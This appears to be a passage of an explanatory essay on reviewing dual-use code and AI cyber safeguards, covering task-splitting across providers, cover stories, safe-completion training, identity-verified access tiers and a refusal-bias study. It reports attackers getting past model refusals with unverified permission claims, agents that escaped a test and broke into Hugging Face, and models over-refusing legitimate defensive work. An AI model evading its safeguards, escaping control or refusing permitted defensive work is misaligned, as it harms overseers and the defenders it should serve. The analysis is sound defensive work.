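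Each of these monitors covers only the requests made to one company's service. The pairs of models that Jones and colleagues tested could easily come from two companies, or from one company and the attacker's own machine, and then neither record would contain the whole task. Companies could share information about suspicious accounts, which would help against people who reuse names, payment details or code. But to recognise three ordinary functions as parts of one program, companies would have to share the ordinary requests of a great many customers, and they would still miss any part written by a model on the attacker's own computer.

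## Judging code by what it does and what it is for

Reviewers inside a firm often have the finished program, whereas an AI provider has to guess at it from whatever requests its monitor receives. The reviewers still have to judge the program without relying on its author's account of it.

One proposal is for the reviewer to set aside the stated context, work out the code's function from the program context, and only then ask about its purpose. The reason for the first step is that, as Alexopoulos and colleagues put it, a vulnerability is present or absent regardless of how the author describes the change.

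The rule can be stated more exactly. Let R(p, s, v) be the reviewer's estimate of the risk from program p, given an unverified story s and verified facts v. For every story s, the proposal requires

R(p, s, v) ≥ R(p, ∅, v),

where ∅ means no story at all. A story may raise the estimate when it conflicts with the code, but it can't lower it. Once the reviewer has confirmed a claim, the claim moves from s to v and can count in the author's favour. This is hard on honest authors, whose true explanations earn them nothing at first. They still have a reason to explain, because a good explanation tells the reviewer where to look and is quick to confirm.

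### Why "ignore the context" is too crude

A reviewer told to ignore the context would disregard the rest of the program along with the cover story. For example, a function that deletes every file older than 30 days is harmless in a folder of temporary files but disastrous in the folder that holds the firm's backups. The folder's name may be in a settings file that the diff doesn't include, so a reviewer who looks only at the function can't tell whether it is harmful. In MOSAIC-Bench, access to the whole project roughly halved the evasion rate for the Claude and GPT reviewers.

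A reviewer can tell the two kinds of context apart by asking whether changing a piece of text, and nothing else, would change how the program behaves. Changing the folder name in the settings file changes which files disappear, so the settings file is program context. Rewriting a comment doesn't change the program's behavior, so a comment is the other kind. The project's history contains both. A reviewer can check which lines changed, but the author writes the messages attached to the changes and, in Git, the system most projects use to keep their history, also supplies the author's name.

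### The address book, step by step

Suppose the office program's upload arrives for review as a "nightly backup" of the user's contacts.

The reviewer begins where the program starts and follows the calls in order, without relying on function names. Each time it launches, the program reads the contacts, packs them into a file, sends the file to a web address and then opens its main window. The code contains no prompt to the user.

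The next step is to trace where the data goes and which powers the program uses to move it. A power is something the program can do on the machine, such as read the address book or open a network connection. The office program may already have had both, one for mail merge and the other for updates, before the change connected them. The reviewer should also check whether the data can come back. Backups exist to recover lost data, so a real one normally has a restore function and stores the data under something that identifies the user. If the program has neither, "backup" describes it poorly. This isn't conclusive, because the author may plan to add the restore function later, but it is evidence that doesn't depend on how well the program is described.

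Then the reviewer asks who is affected and whether they agreed. The user is affected, and the code shows whether a setup screen asks for permission and whether the user can switch the upload off. The people listed in the address book are affected too, and nobody has asked them. That is true of every contact backup, so it can't count heavily against this one, but it would matter a lot if the upload went to an advertising firm.

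The reviewer compares the description with these findings only at this point. The upload runs at every start, not at night, and nobody can restore from it. A mismatch is evidence, though its weight depends on what the wrong statement conceals. Honest descriptions often go out of date, and an error about the hour matters much less than an unmentioned transfer of personal data. One of the changes that Alexopoulos and colleagues tested removed the check that kept users from reaching records beyond their permissions. Its description contained a mock mathematical proof that users could never reach such records. The automated reviewer gave the change ten out of ten for security, although it could have refuted the proof by checking whether any remaining line enforced the permissions.

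Finally, the reviewer verifies any claim the verdict depends on, using sources outside the conversation. To find these claims, the reviewer can check whether the verdict would change if each one were false. Here, the verdict depends on whether the web address belongs to the firm's backup company, and very little on whether the author has ten years of experience. To verify the address, the reviewer should ask the person who manages the firm's backup contract, using contact details from the firm's records and not from the pull request.

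If nobody can confirm the claim, the reviewer can ask for a change that makes the claim matter less. The program could show the user what it is about to send and where, then wait for consent. The firm's administrator could set the address. The function would then be acceptable from almost any author. A chat model with no project to inspect could also write a version that asks for consent before sending, though a competent data thief would remove that step.

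Earlier experiments tested some of these steps separately, such as removing the description and giving reviewers the whole project. None tested the full procedure, so its evasion and false-positive rates are unknown.

### The same code in different hands

The function alone may not show whether a program is harmful, as with the program that may be malware or an ad blocker. The table compares three programs that contain the same upload function.

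| | Backup button | Backup installed by an employer | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the upload runs | When the user presses the button | At every start, without notice | At every start, without notice |
| Whether anyone can restore the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who controls the web address | A company the user chose | The employer | A stranger |
| Whether the user agreed | Yes | Yes, in a workplace policy | No |

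A reviewer can answer the first two questions by reading the code, but often not the last two. A careful thief could also add a working restore function, which would make the thief's program identical to the employer's.

This problem is acute with remote administration tools. A support department uses them to see an employee's screen, copy files and run commands, and a criminal who gets the same tool onto the machine can do the same. Password-testing tools try many passwords against a system, so a firm can use them to find weak staff passwords and an attacker can use them to break in. Some features suggest crime, such as hiding the program from the computer's user, but a red team may also need to hide its program because it is testing whether anyone notices.

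Authorisation makes these tools legitimate. Under OpenAI's policy for its Daybreak cybersecurity programme, dual-use activity is abuse when it involves malicious intent, lacks proper authorisation or exceeds it. None of these conditions is a property of the code. Somebody with authority over a particular system grants permission for particular people, actions and dates, so a professional tester with a genuine contract may still have no right to access a server the contract doesn't cover.

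A coding agent could compare every command with a list of permitted systems, like the one from the bug-bounty researcher in the Talos logs, but somebody has to verify the list first. Customers who apply to Anthropic for cybersecurity access through a cloud provider must run a command that only an administrator of the cloud account can run. A similar test could show that the user controls a system before an agent attacks it. Outside testers don't control their clients' systems, so the clients would have to take the test for them.

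For a few functions, there is no need to ask about permission. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes a category of prohibited uses, including ransomware and mass data theft, that have little or no legitimate defensive application. So few honest people would want such a program that its function is almost enough to establish its purpose.

### Limiting the answer whatever the reason

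A developer can train a model to rely less on its guess about the user's purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Its example is a technical question about igniting a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered one wording of the question and refused another that asked for the same information. OpenAI had trained o3 to judge whether a request sounded malicious.

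Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns to choose between a full answer, a limited answer that stays general, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In a second stage, it receives a reward

r = h × s,

where h scores how helpful the answer is and s how well it complies with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Suppose somebody asks for code to exploit a known weakness. With invented scores, a working exploit might get h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A scanner that tells a firm whether it has the weakness might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours the scanner.

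Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as helpfulness under strict adherence to the policy, but the formula is not quite strict. An answer that goes slightly too far, with h = 1 and s = 0.8, would score 0.8, which is higher than the scanner's score. How often that happens depends on how severely the scoring model grades borderline answers.

OpenAI compared two versions of one model on about 9,000 real prompts on sensitive subjects. The versions differed only in their safety training, with one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The safe-completion version gave safer answers to dual-use prompts and was about as safe on the others. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy then compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. The gain in helpfulness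 was much clearer, as reviewers found the safe-completion answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

This is a good answer to cover stories, because the limit on the output is meant to hold whatever story comes with the request. It does much less against splitting, because the scores depend on one prompt and one answer, and each function of the office program would deserve full marks for safety by itself. Unlike advice, code may also have no "general" version to fall back on, since a vague upload function doesn't run. The best substitute is often a different program. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which the safe completion for an exploit request offers a version scanner and rules for spotting attacks in logs.

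### What developers' rules do with claims

Developers also publish rules for how their models should treat people whose reasons they can't check. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to follow instructions unless they fall into specific categories that call for refusal or a safe completion. These exceptions depend on the kind of instruction, so a plausible reason alone doesn't remove them. Claude's Constitution warns against judging by superficial features, which could include a reassuring sentence in a dishonest request as well as an alarming word in an honest one.

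Both companies do act on one kind of unverified statement, which is a user's admission of malicious intent. Anthropic bars any request that includes one, even from users it has verified. Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, a user who states a wish to do harm cannot get even general information that the policy otherwise allows. It is reasonable to give admissions more weight than claims of good intent, because criminals have good reason to claim to be honest, while few people asking for help falsely claim to be criminals. However, this approach catches only people careless enough to reveal their intent.

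Models have not always followed such a pattern. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded the first group to remove those mentions, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The second comparison is better because the tasks stayed the same.

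Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of permission with attempts to trick them. Yet in the Talos logs, a plain claim of permission was usually enough, according to the team's summary in IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* The findings don't contradict each other, because the models and settings differ. In both, an unchecked claim changed the result. Under the rule at the start of this section, the claim should not lower the estimate of risk in either case, and it should raise the estimate only if something in the request conflicts with it.

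### Checking the person instead of the story

Anyone can make a false claim, so a provider can ask for evidence that is harder to fake. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". OpenAI and Anthropic now both run programmes in which security workers who prove their identity get fewer refusals.

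The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and incident response. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and writing exploits, and Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids. Applicants for the lowest tier describe their work and verify their identity, which for individuals requires a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie. An in-house red team must also document its firm's security programme, provide evidence of its skill, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain forbidden in every tier, so the man with 2,000 televisions could not have got his program by proving his identity.

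OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a standard level and two levels above it, Blue and Red. After approval, the administrator must still enable the access, and it must be switched on for each request. This is a sensible precaution because a stolen account or a confused agent doesn't automatically get the extra freedom.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for a password-testing tool, and 50 of them are criminals. All 1,000 say they have permission, so their statements don't help to tell them apart. If 80% of the honest people and 2% of the criminals can pass an identity check, 760 honest people and one criminal will pass.

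| | Honest | Criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the check | 760 | 1 |
| Fail or don't apply | 190 | 49 |

The provider can be fairly relaxed about those who pass. But about four in five of those left outside are honest too.

The check also verifies the person more than the job. Anthropic asks a red team to confirm that each test has approval, but that confirmation is only the team's word, so a verified tester could still attack a system without permission. The programme makes this riskier for the tester, because the company knows the tester's name and normally keeps the data. Stolen accounts are another weakness, as the attacker who used the web developer's copy of Claude Code showed. Anthropic requires organisations in the programme to replace their access keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works.

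Independent researchers bear most of the burden. Neither company lets individuals apply for its higher tiers, and Blue leaves the standard safeguards in place on OpenAI's newest models. Anthropic places bug-bounty hunters in Defense Access, where they may confirm weaknesses but not develop exploits. Only organisations may do that, although the two activities overlap in practice. The researcher in the Talos logs who gave the agent a careful list of permitted systems would be in the lowest tier, while a large firm with a certificate could apply for the next. People who lack suitable documents, or have good reasons not to show them, get none of this access.

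The burden is lighter for those who qualify. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and people who fail can apply again after a week. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked by Claude Code under an earlier version of the programme and getting approval a few days after registering. Individuals could gain more if companies accepted evidence about the job as well as the person. For example, if a bounty programme confirmed what a researcher may test, someone with no employer could show that their testing is authorised.

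### What refusals cost defenders

The best-supported objection is that cautious models obstruct security defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's staff wanted a language model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

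Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026) uses the case to argue that safeguards slow defenders down, while attackers choose models that don't refuse. Talos writes that the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay, and reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Both could be right, if the team lost time on the blocked requests and then worked much faster than people could by hand. Talos is surely right that most firms could not have switched so easily.

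But the safeguards seem to have reacted to what the material looked like rather than to what the output would do, which is the error that the procedure is meant to avoid. The input was full of attack code, but the output was to be a timeline, a list of signs of intrusion and a list of affected passwords and keys. A timeline of a finished attack doesn't attack anything. The list of passwords and keys is more delicate because a thief could use it too, but a list that names each key without printing it is enough for replacing them. A model that judged its answer by function could have helped with nearly all of this.

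The competition data support the same conclusion. The three models refused 12.2% of the students' requests overall, but 43.8% of those about *hardening*, which means closing off ways into a system and is among the most purely defensive kinds of security work. Campbell and colleagues report that words such as "exploit" raised the refusal rate from 11.2% to 30.5%. But the percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained such words, so roughly seven in eight refusals were of requests without them. The paper's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both an alarming word and a claim of authorisation, appears to be based on about ten requests.

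The overall rate counts vague answers as well as outright refusals, and it comes from models that are now two years old. But it measures how often models fail to help with legitimate work, which tests of harmful requests leave out. Campbell and colleagues want developers to report refusals of legitimate work alongside failures to refuse harmful requests, and code reviewers need the same two rates.

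Judging the function of code better would not help every defender. Somebody who must prove that a weakness is real may need a working exploit, which would work equally well for an attacker. Verified access is the more direct answer there, provided that the firm arranges it beforehand, since a two-day review is slow during a break-in. Verification also doesn't keep stolen passwords inside the firm's own systems, which was the other advantage Hugging Face found in using its own model. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data, though some organisations are exempt.

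Talos recommends that firms measure how often their models refuse, and keep an alternative that they control. They could run a model on their own hardware, rent capacity without the provider's filters, or share a model across an industry. Talos also describes a gateway that detects refusals and automatically sends those requests to an unrestricted model. Talos doesn't discuss the danger that, if the requests come from a dishonest employee or a hijacked agent, the gateway will send the most suspicious ones to a model that won't refuse them. A firm could have a person approve each of these requests, but that would lose some of the speed it wanted. Talos does want safeguards, but under the firm's control. Hugging Face, which had the best reason to complain, wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

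### Projects too large to understand

The procedure requires a description of what the assembled code does, but no person or model can fully describe what a million-line project does. In the experiments on descriptions, models did poorly even on single files, and the small reviewer Gemma did worse when it had the whole project.

A reviewer can learn a lot about a change by tracing only what it touches. Even a very large program may open network connections in only a few places, and the reviewer can work backwards from those to the data that reaches them. Automated reviewers already have some of the means to do this, since tools such as Claude Code can search a project's files and history when reviewing a change.

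The firm can also reduce what the reviewer needs to understand. If the operating system lets the office program connect only to addresses on a short list, the reviewer has to check the list and any additions to it, and an upload to any other address fails even if everyone misses it in the code. This works for data that leaves by a known route. It does little against a missing permission check, where the program sends private data to the wrong customer through an allowed connection. To catch such flaws, the reviewer still has to understand the logic, and may have to conclude that nobody understands a large change well enough to approve it. The author can then split the change into smaller ones, as long as somebody later reviews them together.

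### Models outside the rules

Training, published rules and identity checks restrict people who use a company's own service, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can ignore all of them. Talos points out that some of these models refuse few requests, and that people can remove the safety training from others. It also argues that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability. If so, strict rules on hosted models mainly restrict honest users.

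The recovered logs count against the strongest version of this argument. The attacker OALABS followed kept returning to Claude and Codex after they blocked him. He could have used a model without such blocks, so he presumably found the hosted ones better or more convenient. Rules that make attackers work harder can be worth having even when a determined attacker can avoid them, but they become less useful as the alternatives improve. Open-weight models help attackers, but they also gave Hugging Face an alternative, so restricting them would also hurt defenders.

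The review procedure doesn't depend on whether a model wrote the code, or on which model did. A firm that examines a pull request can trace the contacts to the web address whatever tool the author used. But the procedure can't protect people who download a program that nobody submitted for review.
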